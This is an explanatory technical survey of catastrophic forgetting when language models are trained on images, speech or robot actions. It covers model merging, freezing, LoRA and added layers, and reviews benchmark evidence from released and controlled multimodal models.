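# Forgetting when a language model learns new modalities, and model merging as a remedy

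## How a language model is extended to images, speech and actions

A large language model is a neural network trained on text. To build a model that also accepts photographs, transcribes speech or steers a robot arm, developers usually take an existing language model and train it further on the new *modality*. A modality is a kind of input or output, such as text, images, speech or robot actions. The model before this further training is the *base model*, and the model after it is the *adapted model*.

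The adapted model should keep all of the base model's text abilities, but it often loses some of them. A model that has just learned to transcribe speech may answer exam questions worse than before, or stop following written instructions. This loss is called *catastrophic forgetting*. One of the ways to limit it that needs the least computation is *model merging*, which combines the weights (the numbers set by training) of two or more models with the same architecture into a single model without further training. Here, the models being merged are the base model and the adapted one. What merging can repair depends on which weights are added for the new modality and which existing weights are changed, so this section first describes the parts of the model.

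### Inside a language model

A language model works on *tokens*, short pieces of text such as words or fragments of words, drawn from a fixed list called the *vocabulary*. A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens and replaces each with its number in the list.

The survey *Recent Advances in Speech Language Models* (2024) divides the rest of the model into an embedding matrix, a stack of Transformer blocks and an output matrix. The *embedding matrix* is a table with one row per token. Each row is a vector, or list of numbers. For token 500, the model fetches row 500. In Meta's Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, each row has 4,096 numbers.

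The *Transformer layers* then rework these vectors. Every layer has an attention step, in which the vector at each position takes in information from the vectors at other positions (in an ordinary language model, only earlier ones), and a feed-forward step, which transforms each vector by itself. Both steps add their result to the vector that came in. Leaving out some rescaling, a layer that receives X computes

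H = X + Attention(X), and then Y = H + FeedForward(H).

If both steps yield zero, the layer passes its input through untouched, a property that one of the remedies for forgetting exploits.

At the top sits the *output head*, another matrix with one row per token. The model multiplies the last vector by each row, which gives one score, or logit, per token. With a vocabulary of 32,022 tokens, as in the Llama model that *Vocabulary Expansion of Large Language Models via Kullback-Leibler-Based Self-Distillation* (2025) works with, that makes 32,022 logits. The *softmax* function turns them into probabilities for the next token:

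p(i) = exp(z(i)) / [exp(z(1)) + exp(z(2)) + … + exp(z(V))],

where z(i) is the logit of token i and V the size of the vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. Their probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%. Now add a fourth token with logit 1. The first three logits stay the same, yet their probabilities fall to 53%, 20% and 7%, because the newcomer has joined the sum in the denominator.

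Training compares these probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the weights to make that token more likely. Some recent models, called masked-diffusion models, learn to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a passage instead of predicting the next one, but they have the same three parts.

The *token rows* are the rows of the embedding matrix and the output head, each of which belongs to one token. The *shared weights* are all the other weights, mainly the Transformer layers, which are used to process every token.

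### The encoder route: an image as vectors

Transformer layers operate on vectors, wherever the vectors come from. The *encoder route* uses this by having a separate network, the *encoder*, turn an image or a recording into vectors. A small *connector* then converts those vectors to the length the language model expects, and the vocabulary stays the same.

*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a simple case, Google's Gemma 3 (the title refers to merging pieces of an image, not models). The system cuts an image of 896 by 896 pixels into squares of 14 by 14 pixels, which gives a 64 by 64 grid of 4,096 patches. An encoder called SigLIP, with about 417 million weights, produces one vector for each patch. Averaging over neighbouring patches shrinks the grid to 16 by 16, or 256 vectors. The connector is a single matrix multiplication that brings each vector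 to the language model's width. The 256 vectors then go into the prompt alongside the text embeddings, and the Transformer layers process them all together. Researchers call these vectors visual tokens, but they have no rows in the vocabulary, so the output head can't produce them.

*AMALIA-VL* (2026) tested several connectors for a Portuguese model, including a linear one like Gemma's, and got the best results from a small two-layer network. *Aya Vision* (2025), by Dash, Nan and colleagues, also uses two layers. Its models, from the company Cohere, handle 23 languages and split large pictures into as many as 12 tiles plus a thumbnail of the whole. In the version with 32 billion weights, each tile or thumbnail yields 1,024 patches. The system stacks the vectors of every 2 by 2 block of patches into one longer vector, which leaves 256 vectors per tile or thumbnail and at most 3,328 in all.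 The connector for this version has 428 million weights.

Dash and colleagues trained in two steps. In the first step, they froze the encoder and the language model, meaning that training could not change their weights, and trained only the connector. The language model's text abilities therefore stayed exactly the same as the base model's. In the second step, they kept only the encoder frozen and trained the connector and the language model together on about 10 million examples of questions and tasks about images. This step changed the language model's original weights, so it could cause forgetting.

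Speech can also be added through an encoder. In *SSR*, Tan, Inaguma and colleagues (2025) built a connector that expands a speech encoder's vectors from 768 numbers to the 4,096 that Llama 3 uses. The connector also compresses the recording to one vector for each token of its transcript. They first froze the language model and trained the connector to match the model's own embeddings of the transcript. They then unfroze the language model and trained it on the speech vectors. In early trials that skipped the first stage, the language model suffered from forgetting.

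This route adds an input but no output. To generate images or speech, a model also needs either a separate generator connected after it or new entries in its vocabulary.

### The token route: speech as vocabulary

The *token route* turns the new modality into discrete tokens and adds them to the vocabulary. The language model can then read and write them the same way it does text.

*Dynin-Omni* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a speech tokenizer that contains an encoder and a *codebook*, a fixed list of 4,096 numbered speech units. The encoder turns the waveform into vectors, and the tokenizer replaces each vector with the number of one speech unit, 25 times a second. A three-second utterance becomes 75 whole numbers. The developers place the codebook after the existing vocabulary so that these numbers don't overlap with those of the text tokens. In a toy model with 1,000 text tokens,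 numbered from 0 to 999, speech unit 17 would become token 1,017.

Kim and colleagues started with a model that had 126,080 text tokens and 8,192 image tokens. They added 4,096 speech tokens, for a total of 138,368, not counting a few control tokens. They needed no new tokens for video because they treat a video as a series of images. *Omni-Diffusion* (2026) describes a larger expansion, adding 16,384 speech tokens and 8,192 image tokens to a text model at once.

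Each new token needs a row in the embedding matrix, so that the model can take it as input, and a row in the output head, so that the model can predict it. *SpeechGPT* (2023), an early example of this approach, started these rows with random numbers. *Ichigo* (2024), a voice assistant built on Llama 3.1, switched to starting each new row at the average of all the old ones because random rows made training converge slowly.

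After that, training uses the same prediction task. The model learns speech recognition from sequences of speech tokens followed by their transcripts, and speech synthesis from the reverse order. When the model generates speech tokens, a separate program, the detokenizer, converts them back into sound.

A single token for each moment of speech captures the words better than the voice. *OpusLM* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses nine tokens for each of 50 frames a second: one *semantic* token, which helps mainly with understanding, and eight *acoustic* tokens, which help mainly with generating sound. That is 450 tokens a second, far more than a transcript of the same speech would need. To keep sequences short, the model adds together the nine embeddings at each position, so the Transformer layers process only 50 positions a second, and the output head predicts nine tokens at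 each one. It also shifts the second token by one frame, the third by two, and so on, so that it can use a frame's earlier tokens when it predicts the later ones.

Speech can also be represented as tokens without enlarging the model's vocabulary. *Speech Recognition With LLMs Adapted to Disordered Speech Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sorts speech into 1,024 clusters and gives them the numbers of the 1,024 rarest text tokens, mostly uncommon characters. The embedding matrices keep their size, but the reused rows lose their original meanings.

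Robot actions can also be represented as tokens. Developers divide the range of each movement, such as the rotation of a wrist, into small intervals and assign a token to each interval, so a motion becomes a short string of tokens. Other developers keep the vocabulary unchanged and attach a separate module that outputs the movements as numbers. Developers usually start with a model that already accepts both images and text, so it could lose abilities in both.

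The two routes put their new weights in different places:

| | Encoder route | Token route |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | Encoder and connector | Additional token rows in the embedding matrix and output head |
| Vocabulary | Unchanged, apart from a few markers | Larger by the size of the codebook |
| Old shared weights | Change only if developers also train the language model | Change in ordinary training |
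| Old token rows | Change only if developers also train the language model | Change in ordinary training, unless developers freeze them |
| New kinds of output | None without a separate generator | Speech, images or actions, through a detokenizer |

### Forgetting and the usual countermeasures

In 1989, McCloskey and Cohen described a small network that learned one set of addition facts and then lost them while learning a second set, a problem they called "catastrophic interference". *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) cites their work and Ratcliff's 1990 study of recognition memory as background to the same problem in language models. A language model forgets because one set of weights carries all its abilities. Training on speech adjusts those weights to improve speech predictions, and nothing in the training objective protects the other abilities.

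A model can lose almost all of an earlier ability when it is trained on a new modality. *TwinBrainVLA* (2026) reports that training the image-understanding model Qwen3-VL only on robot data cut its score from 88.87% to 0.04% on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if particular objects appear in a picture.

Developers rely on five main countermeasures:

- *Freezing* keeps the old weights fixed and trains only new parts such as a connector. It protects the base model fully, but the language model itself can't adapt.
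- *LoRA*, short for low-rank adaptation, also freezes the original weights, and trains a small correction to them. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 (16.8 million weights), the correction is the product of two thin matrices. At a rank of 16, a common setting, those hold about 131,000 weights.
- *Text replay* mixes text-only data into the training on the new modality. Tian and colleagues made text half of their mixture. Replay works best with text like that of the original training, and most developers of open models don't publish theirs.
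- *Added layers* put new capacity beside the old. Yano, Suzuki and Watanabe (2026), in *Adapting Text LLMs to Speech via Multimodal Depth Up-Scaling*, insert new Transformer layers into a frozen model and set them up so that at first they pass their input through untouched. Taking the layers out again restores the base model exactly.
- *Merging* lets forgetting happen and repairs it afterwards, by mixing the old weights back in.

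Developers often combine these methods. In Yano and colleagues' model, for instance, the embedding rows for speech tokens are trainable while the old rows stay frozen. A team can also use text replay during training and merge models at the end.

### Merging, worked for one weight

The simplest merge is a weighted average. For every weight in the model,

merged = (1 − α) × base + α × adapted.

The *merging ratio* α (alpha) is the adapted model's share of the average. At α = 0 the result is the base model, and at α = 1 it is the adapted model.

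Suppose a weight is 0.80 in the base model and training on images moves it to 0.30. With α = 0.4, the merged value is 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.48 + 0.12 = 0.60. Training changed the weight by −0.50, and the merge keeps 40% of that change. A program repeats this calculation for billions of weights. Merging needs no training data, and the merged model takes no more compute to run than either original model. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, contrast this with an ensemble, which runs several models and combines their answers.

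Averaging the weights of the adapted model and the base model gives a usable network because the adapted model began as a copy of the base model. Averaging two networks trained separately from scratch generally doesn't, even when each works well on its own.

The formula also requires that every weight have a counterpart in the other model. This is easy to arrange on the encoder route. Dash and colleagues average the two versions of the language model and take the encoder and connector from the adapted model, since the base model has neither. On the token route, the adapted model's embedding matrix and output head have more rows than the base model's, so the merge needs a rule for both the new rows and the old ones. Kim and colleagues average the shared weights with α = 0.4, take the old token rows from the base model and take the new ones from the adapted model. This is a case of *selective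 merging*, which uses different ratios for different weights or merges only some of them.

### How researchers measure what a model has kept

To measure forgetting, researchers give the base model and the adapted model the same text tests and compare the scores. The most common test, MMLU, has multiple-choice questions on dozens of school, university and professional subjects. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%, and a model that falls from 50% to 26% has lost practically everything the test can detect. GSM8K contains grade-school arithmetic word problems that take several steps to solve, and MATH contains harder problems from high-school competitions. IFEval measures whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. HarmBench measures how often a model complies with harmful requests, which matters because training on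 a new modality can weaken a model's refusals as well as its knowledge.

None of these tests grades the quality of ordinary written answers, so researchers use a *win rate*. Two models answer the same prompts, a judge picks the better answer to each, and a model's win rate is the share of prompts on which it beats the other. The judge is usually another language model. Dash and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet for prompts with images. A win rate depends on the judge and the chosen opponent, and win rates against different opponents aren't directly comparable. Win rates are still useful because, as Dash and colleagues point out, a model can keep most of its score on academic tests while its open-ended answers get clearly worse.

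Speech researchers measure performance on the new modality by the *word error rate*, which is the number of words that a transcript gets wrong, leaves out or wrongly inserts, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. If the speaker said "a cold wind blew all night" and the model wrote "a gold wind blew night", the transcript has one wrong word and one missing word out of six, an error rate of 33%. Because insertions count as errors, the rate can pass 100%, and one of Kim and colleagues' half-trained models scored 131.8%. The usual test material is LibriSpeech, a collection of recordings from public-domain audiobooks, with a "clean" part and a harder "other" part. To evaluate speech synthesis, researchers transcribe the artificial speech with a recognition system and compute the same rate against the text that the model had to speak.

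## Text abilities of released multimodal models compared with their base models

Researchers can measure forgetting in many published models without training any themselves. In *Is Extending Modality The Right Path Towards Omni-Modality?*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared six adapted models with four base models. All six use the encoder route, and their developers did not freeze the language model.

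### Qwen2 and its image and video versions

Most of the evidence concerns Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-weight chat model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and three multimodal models adapted from it. Alibaba trained one of them, Qwen2-VL-7B, on more than 1.4 trillion tokens of image and video data. The other two belong to LLaVA, a family of open image models. The single-image version of LLaVA-OneVision was trained on 8.5 million image examples, and LLaVA-Video on the same number plus 1.6 million examples that included video. Zhu and colleagues also tested the 72-billion-weight Qwen2 against Qwen2-VL-72B.

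The comparison also uses several tests not described so far. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with up to ten answer options, and MMMLU is MMLU in other languages. GPQA has graduate-level science questions with four options. HumanEval+ has 164 programming tasks, scored by running the code. QuALITY asks questions about long texts. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, except for HarmBench, where it gives the rate of harmful compliance, so lower is better.

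| Test | Qwen2-7B | Qwen2-VL-7B | LLaVA-Video | LLaVA-OneVision | Qwen2-72B | Qwen2-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 66.2 | 66.5 | 66.6 | 65.4 | 79.0 | 81.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 35.1 | 40.0 | 37.7 | 37.9 | 48.7 | 50.2 |
| MMMLU | 51.4 | 51.4 | 48.9 | 48.2 | 67.0 | 68.7 |
| IFEval | 58.2 | 48.6 | 48.8 | 28.6 | 81.4 | 62.9 |
| MATH | 60.0 | 49.8 | 47.2 | 14.6 | 70.0 | 64.7 |
| GPQA | 13.6 | 10.6 | 8.6 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 9.6 |
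| HumanEval+, one attempt | 54.2 | 37.6 | 41.8 | 0.0 | 72.5 | 47.7 |
| HumanEval+, ten attempts | 93.4 | 92.1 | 92.1 | 0.0 | 93.4 | 96.7 |
| QuALITY | 85.7 | 90.5 | 76.2 | 76.2 | 85.7 | 90.5 |
| HarmBench | 15.9 | 11.4 | 36.0 | 34.1 | 1.5 | 11.2 |

The clearest losses are in mathematics and instruction following. Qwen2-VL-7B falls 10.2 points on MATH, or about 510 of the 5,000 problems, and 9.6 points on IFEval. LLaVA-Video loses similar amounts. Chance is a poor explanation for drops this large on tests of this size.

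With one attempt at each coding task, Qwen2-VL-7B scores 37.6%, compared with 54.2% for its base model. With ten attempts, where one correct program is enough, the two models score almost the same. So the adapted model can still solve nearly all the tasks it could solve before, but any single attempt is more likely to fail. Zhu and colleagues sampled the answers at a temperature of 1.0, which means each token was drawn at random according to the model's raw probabilities. If image training spread those probabilities more widely, single attempts would suffer most. The loss might be smaller at a lower temperature, where the model nearly always outputs its most likely token.

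Knowledge is the only area with gains. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen2-VL-7B rises from 35.1% to 40.0%, and the two LLaVA models gain between 2 and 3 points. Zhu and colleagues think that images and video bring in new knowledge, and that more training data brings in more of it. Their results only partly support the second claim, because LLaVA-OneVision learned from less data than LLaVA-Video and gained slightly more, and the 7B models barely changed on the ordinary MMLU. Image datasets also contain a lot of text, such as captions, questions and explanations, which could have taught the models facts without the images.

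Zhu and colleagues also suggest that video training may help with long documents, because a video clip is a very long sequence, typically about 4,000 tokens. Their evidence is the rise from 85.7% to 90.5% on QuALITY. But the set they used has 21 questions, so the rise is from 18 correct answers to 19. LLaVA-Video, which was also trained on video, answered 16 correctly.

The safety results are mixed. Both LLaVA models built from Qwen2 comply with harmful requests more than twice as often as the base model. LLaVA-1.5, an older image model built on the chat model Vicuna, complies with 44.4% of harmful requests, compared with 24.6% for Vicuna. Qwen2-VL-7B complies slightly less often than its base model, but Qwen2-VL-72B complies much more often than its own, at 11.2% compared with 1.5%. The two Qwen2-VL models have nearly the same rate (11.4% and 11.2%) although their base models were far apart.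 This may be because the rate comes mostly from Alibaba's later tuning of Qwen2-VL and little of the base models' refusal training survived, but nobody has tested that on these models.

### Scores that probably measure something else

The GPQA scores can't be taken at face value. Random guessing gives about 25%, yet none of the ten models that Zhu and colleagues tested scored above 14%, and the 72B Qwen2 scored lower than the 7B one. The scoring program probably could not find an answer in much of the models' output. The differences are tiny in any case. Of the 198 questions, Qwen2-VL-7B answered six fewer correctly than its base model, and Qwen2-VL-72B answered one fewer.

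LLaVA-OneVision's code score of 0.0 is also hard to believe as a measure of programming skill. The model solved none of 164 tasks in ten attempts each, while LLaVA-Video, which has the same base model and similar training data, solved 92.1% of them. Qwen-7B-Chat, a base model with no image or audio training, also scores 0.0 on this test. A mismatch between the format of the answers and the format the scoring program accepts would explain both zeros.

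Image training can easily change the form of a model's answers. Dash and colleagues found that the answers in the open image datasets they collected averaged only 14 words. A model that learns to reply in a few words will skip the working in a MATH problem and may return no usable program. This makes the model less useful, but its knowledge may be intact, and a different prompt might restore its performance.

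*Is Text All You Need?* (2026) shows how much answer format alone can change a score. It includes a text-only check of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before and after speech training. On the arithmetic test GSM8K, the base model scored 8.11% when the scoring program accepted only answers in one particular format, and 69.45% when it accepted any clear final answer. The speech-trained model scored 68.69% and 69.52%. Its large gain under the strict rule came from learning the format, which was in its training data, rather than from better arithmetic. On IFEval, the speech-trained model scored 10.9 points lower than the base model, a loss close to Qwen2-VL-7B's.

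Zhu and colleagues give Qwen2-Audio's base model four different names: Qwen2-7B-Instruct in the list of models, Qwen-7B-Instruct in one table, Qwen-7B-Chat in the results table, and Qwen2-7B-Chat in the discussion. Qwen2-Audio scores 41.9% on MMLU, which is 3.5 points above Qwen-7B-Chat and 24.3 points below Qwen2-7B-Instruct. The scores fit Qwen-7B-Chat much better as the base model, but a conclusion about audio should not rest on this pair. Zhu and colleagues also write that every adapted model except Qwen2-VL-7B became less safe, but their table shows Qwen2-Audio falling from 8.2% to 0.0% on HarmBench, where lower is safer. Qwen2-Audio scores 2.2% on MATH, so it may fail to carry out harmful requests simply because it is weak.

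Whether a multimodal model scores above or below its base model can depend on the test set-up. Zhu and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 beat Vicuna by 3.4 points on MMLU and scored 19.6% on MATH against Vicuna's 6.1%, contrary to their general finding that reasoning suffers. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) reports the opposite for the same two model families, with LLaVA consistently doing worse than Vicuna on text-only questions from MMLU and the school-science test ARC, even though both models received identical text and used the same decoding settings. Vicuna's scores are low enough on most of these tests that small differences in prompting could easily change which model scores higher.

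### Open-ended answers

Dash and colleagues also measured win rates on text. They compared four image models with their own base models on m-ArenaHard, a set of difficult text prompts in 23 languages, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge which answer was better. Every adapted model did worse than the model it came from:

| Adapted model | Win rate against its own base model |
|---|---|
| Molmo-7B | −44.1% |
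| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −22.1% |
| Pangea-7B | −16.4% |
| Aya Vision-8B (after merging with its base model) | −5.9% |

These figures appear to be the win rate minus the loss rate, so a model that won 39% of the comparisons and lost 61% would score −22%.

Text-only data made up about 10% of the training mixture for both Molmo and Pangea. This text replay did not keep their open-ended answers from getting worse, and Pangea's results on academic benchmarks were uneven. It scored 24.0% on IFEval, the lowest of the ten models that Dash and colleagues tested.

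Part of Molmo's 44-point deficit may be lost ability in the 22 languages other than English, which an English-only test would miss. Its developers don't claim that it supports several languages, and in the comparisons with images, Dash and colleagues found it far more competitive in English than in the other languages. The developers of the best-scoring model also ran the comparison themselves, though they used an outside judge.

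### Does size protect a model?

Zhu and colleagues found that the losses in reasoning were smaller at 72 billion weights than at 7 billion. They attribute this to large models having many weights that matter little for text and can absorb the changes from image training. This explanation is reasonable and consistent with the MATH results, where the 7B model lost 10.2 points and the 72B model lost 5.3.

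Most of the other large changes contradict the claim. On IFEval, the 72B model lost 18.5 points and the 7B model 9.6. On HumanEval+ with one attempt, they lost 24.8 and 16.6 points. The 72B model started from higher scores, but it also lost a larger share of them, 23% against 16% on IFEval and 34% against 31% on single-attempt HumanEval+. HarmBench results got worse only for the 72B model. The remaining support for the claim is the GPQA result, which depends on a few questions, and the ten-attempt code score, where every Qwen2 model except LLaVA-OneVision was already above 90%.

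Alibaba's newer Qwen3-VL image models allow a cleaner comparison. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Bai, Cai and colleagues, 2025) gives their text scores at sizes from 2 to 235 billion weights and compares three of the sizes with updated text-only models from July 2025. Two of the three are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. One uses 3 billion of its 30 billion weights, and the other uses 22 billion of its 235 billion. The table gives the image model's score minus the text model's, in percentage points.

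| Test | 4B | 30B (3B active) | 235B (22B active) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | −2.5 | −0.6 | −1.2 |
| GPQA | −6.1 | 0.0 | −3.2 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | −0.8 | +8.0 | +4.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | +2.8 | −0.6 | +2.5 |
| IFEval | −1.1 | +1.1 | −0.9 |
| MultiIF (instructions in several languages) | −7.5 | −1.8 | −1.2 |
| Creative Writing | −11.2 | −1.4 | −1.0 |
| Arena-Hard (win rate) | −13.0 | −10.5 | −1.8 |

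Here size seems to help with open-ended writing, since the largest model is nearly level with its text-only counterpart and the smallest is far behind. The first five rows don't follow this pattern. Academic scores can also miss a decline. For example, the 30B model matches or beats its counterpart on GPQA, AIME and IFEval, but its win rate on Arena-Hard is more than 10 points lower.

Qwen3-VL also comes in "thinking" versions, which write out long reasoning before they answer. Among these, the larger models lost more on hard mathematics. On HMMT, a set of competition problems, the model with 4 billion weights lost 2.4 points, the 30B model 3.8 and the 235B model 6.5. The 235B model also lost 4 points each on GPQA and LiveCodeBench. Size may protect some abilities in some training recipes, but bigger models don't always forget less.

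### Models that also learn to hear and speak

An "omni" model handles text, images, sound and video, and usually speaks as well. Zhu and colleagues set Qwen2.5-Omni, with 7 billion weights, beside the text-only Qwen2.5-7B. It scored lower on all four tests they list:

- MMLU-Pro: 56.3% to 47.0%
- GPQA: 36.4% to 30.8%
- MATH: 75.5% to 71.5%
- HumanEval: 84.8% to 78.7%

The average drop is 6.3 points. Knowledge scores, which had improved in the image models, fell the most. The GPQA scores are far above the 13.6% that Zhu and colleagues found for Qwen2-7B, probably both because the test was run or scored differently and because the model is better.

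Alibaba's *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes the 30B model's text abilities as "on par" with those of the text-only Qwen3-30B from July 2025. Its table shows the omni model behind on 10 of 11 tests, and about 3.5 points lower on average across all 11. Much of the gap comes from ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles, where the score fell from 90.0% to 76.0%. IFEval dropped from 84.7% to 81.0%. The only gain was on AIME 2025, from 61.3% to 65.0%. The thinking version instead scored lower on AIME, falling from 85.0% to 73.7%, and on BFCL, which tests whether a model calls software tools correctly, falling from 72.4% to 63.2%. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so swings of a few points are weak evidence.

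The newest pair, in the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026), has closer scores. Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, which has hundreds of billions of weights, scored lower than Qwen3.5-Plus-Instruct on 12 of 14 text tests. On the two instruction-following tests, it scored the same on IFEval and 1.5 points higher on IFBench. The average difference across the 14 tests is about 1.4 points. The largest loss, from 62.0% to 57.0%, was on AA-LCR, which tests reasoning over long documents. The Qwen team credits the good instruction-following scores to two late stages of training. One trained the model to answer spoken questions as well as it answers the same questions in writing, and the other was reinforcement learning on long conversations.

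The shrinking gap from Qwen2.5-Omni to Qwen3.5-Omni is encouraging, but the three comparisons use different tests and models of very different sizes. In the last comparison, the Qwen team calls Qwen3.5-Plus-Instruct the "text-only counterpart", but that model could already process images and video, and the team also uses it as a rival on image and video tests. The small losses therefore reflect only the addition of hearing and speech, and exclude any text ability lost when the model learned to process images and video.

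Speech models from other developers lose more. In *S³-Bench* (2026), a test of voice assistants on scientific questions, nearly all the speech models did worse than their text-only base models. VITA-Audio and MiMo-Audio dropped by more than 10%, and the others by more than 5%. Some of this drop probably has causes other than forgetting. The base models read the questions as text, and if a voice assistant has to listen to them, it may also mishear them or reason less well from sound.

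Researchers can separate forgetting from the effect of spoken input by also giving the adapted model the questions in writing. *Understanding the Modality Gap* (2025) did this with several speech models and found that they scored about 25% lower on spoken questions than their base models did on written ones. When the adapted models read the questions, they scored 8.79% lower than the base models. The switch to speech accounted for the other 16.46%. If the same split held in S³-Bench, forgetting would account for about a third of the drops there.

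### What released models can't settle

A before-and-after table of released models doesn't show why one model lost more text ability than another, because nothing was held constant between them. LLaVA-Video and Qwen2-VL, for example, differ in their data, training length, connector, order of training stages and many smaller choices, any of which could explain why one keeps more of its code skill than the other. Zhu and colleagues attribute some gaps between models to video, audio or the amount of data, but these explanations remain guesses because there is only one model for each combination.

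The choice of base model can also change the result substantially. The original Qwen3-30B text model scores 21.6% on AIME, and the matching Qwen3-VL model scores 69.3%. Compared with the version of the text model that Alibaba updated in July 2025, the gain is only 8 points. Most of the first gap clearly has nothing to do with images, since Alibaba got nearly the same improvement by training the text-only model further. Using the older model as the baseline would therefore exaggerate how much vision training improves math ability.

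Later tuning also makes these comparisons harder to interpret. Developers first pre-train a language model on text and then tune it to chat, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Dash and colleagues added images to a model that had already been through both stages, so their base model shows what the model could do before images were added. The Qwen3.5-Omni developers seem to have branched off earlier, with multimodal pre-training first and chat tuning afterwards. Qwen3.5-Plus-Instruct and the omni model would then have been tuned separately from a shared earlier model, and the omni model could score lower on a test because it was tuned less for that ability, not because it forgot it. Tuning can also hide forgetting. The Qwen3.5-Omni team trained separate specialist models, including ones for text tasks, and then trained the omni model to copy their answers, which could restore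 abilities that the earlier stages had damaged.

These comparisons lack a matching model that had the same amount of text training and no images. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) includes such models, but it studies models that learn text and images together from the start. Every model was trained on 250 billion tokens of text, and some were also trained on up to 75 billion tokens of multimodal data. Across six sizes, from 71 million to 3 billion weights, the average score on 16 text tests stayed about the same regardless of the amount of multimodal data. These models had no earlier abilities to forget, so the result doesn't directly apply to a finished language model that learns images later. It does make it less likely that images harm text skills simply by taking up room in the network, at least at these sizes. On spatial reasoning questions posed only in text,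 the models trained with images did better than the text-only ones, and their lead grew with model size.

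## Controlled training experiments on what causes the forgetting

In a controlled experiment, researchers start several training runs from the same base model, use the same data and vary one thing between runs, such as which weights training can update. Any difference in the runs' text scores then comes from that change. Most such experiments have taught speech to language models with fewer than 10 billion weights.

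### Speech recognition training can wipe out measured text skills

Yano and colleagues used two SmolLM2 models, which are small open language models, with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights. They took the token route and trained on about 48,000 hours of English recordings with transcripts. They left out text replay so that it could not hide the forgetting.

The experiments compared full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, with LoRA and with adding new layers to a frozen model. To make the comparison fair, the LoRA rank was raised until LoRA had as many trainable weights as the new layers (200 million in the small model and 660 million in the large one). The text score in the table is the average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests, and the word error rates are for the clean and "other" parts of LibriSpeech.

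| Method | 360M: word errors (%) | 360M: text (%) | 1.7B: word errors (%) | 1.7B: text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 56.8 | – | 69.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 2.7 / 6.0 | 34.6 | 2.3 / 5.6 | 36.5 |
| LoRA | 11.3 / 17.3 | 34.9 | 3.2 / 7.1 | 33.4 |
| New layers, spread evenly | 3.1 / 6.7 | 54.9 | 2.4 / 5.5 | 60.8 |
| New layers, upper half only | 3.5 / 7.5 | 55.9 | 2.9 / 6.3 | 66.4 |
| New layers, lower half only | 3.4 / 7.4 | 51.0 | 2.9 / 6.3 | 58.5 |

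A score of 36.5% sounds like a model that still knows a fair amount. It isn't. Five of the eight tests (MMLU, OpenBookQA, HellaSwag and the two parts of ARC) normally offer four options, so guessing scores 25%. The other three (BoolQ, PIQA and WinoGrande) offer two, so guessing scores 50%. The average for pure guessing is therefore

(5 × 25 + 3 × 50) / 8 = 34.4%.

Full fine-tuning and LoRA both left the models within about two points of that level. These runs can't show which method causes more forgetting, because scores had almost no room to fall further under either. The larger model dropped more, 32.6 points against 22.2, only because it started higher.

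Chance-level accuracy doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone from the weights, since a model fine-tuned to write transcripts may assign odd probabilities to the answer options. But the damage also appears in open-ended tasks. Yano and colleagues gave the 1.7B models a recorded sentence and asked for a French translation, a simpler version or a summary, with a few examples in the prompt. In the examples they show, the fully fine-tuned model wrote "in in in in in" each time. The model with added layers gave a sensible answer to all three requests, although it had trained only on transcription.

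All the runs also enlarged the vocabulary with speech tokens, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the loss those tokens caused.

### New layers in a frozen model

Yano and colleagues added a quarter as many layers as the model already had, which was 8 new layers for the 360M model and 6 for the 1.7B model. Each new layer starts as a copy of the original layer just before it, except that the matrices producing the outputs of the attention and feed-forward steps are set to zero. The new layer's output therefore equals its input, and the enlarged model initially behaves exactly like the base model. The new layers can still be trained because the zeroed matrices multiply nonzero vectors, so they receive gradients at the first training step. Once these matrices are no longer zero, the weights before them in the layer receive gradients too.

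Removing the new layers restores the base model, but the model needs them to handle speech, and the table gives scores with them in place. With evenly spread layers, the 1.7B model scored 26.4 points above guessing, compared with 34.6 for the base model, so it kept about three quarters of its measured ability. The 360M model kept about nine tenths.

At both model sizes, text accuracy fell least when the new layers were in the upper half of the network, nearest the output, more when they were in the middle, and most when they were in the lower half. A likely reason is that a new layer low in the network changes the vectors that every frozen layer above it receives, and those layers never trained on such vectors. Speech recognition was best with the new layers spread evenly, so a developer has to choose between better speech recognition and better text accuracy.

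Identity initialization seems to matter less than freezing. Yano and colleagues tested this with E-Branchformer, a layer type designed for speech recognition that adds a convolution branch for short stretches of sound. The 1.7B model scored 62.3% on text with identity initialization and 62.1% when the matrix that joins the branches was initialized randomly. Word error rates were slightly lower with identity initialization, at 2.3% versus 2.5% on clean speech. The model with E-Branchformer layers matched or beat full fine-tuning at speech recognition.

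Freezing the language model hurts performance on the new modality if the new parts are too simple. In *VoiceTextBlender*, Peng, Puvvada and colleagues (2024) froze a Gemma language model with 2.5 billion weights and trained only the speech encoder and the connector. Text scores stayed the same, but the word error rate on English recordings was 10.0%, compared with 7.8% when they also trained the language model with LoRA. The frozen version also did much worse at answering questions about recordings, scoring 0.03 out of 1 on one test, compared with 0.83 for the LoRA version.

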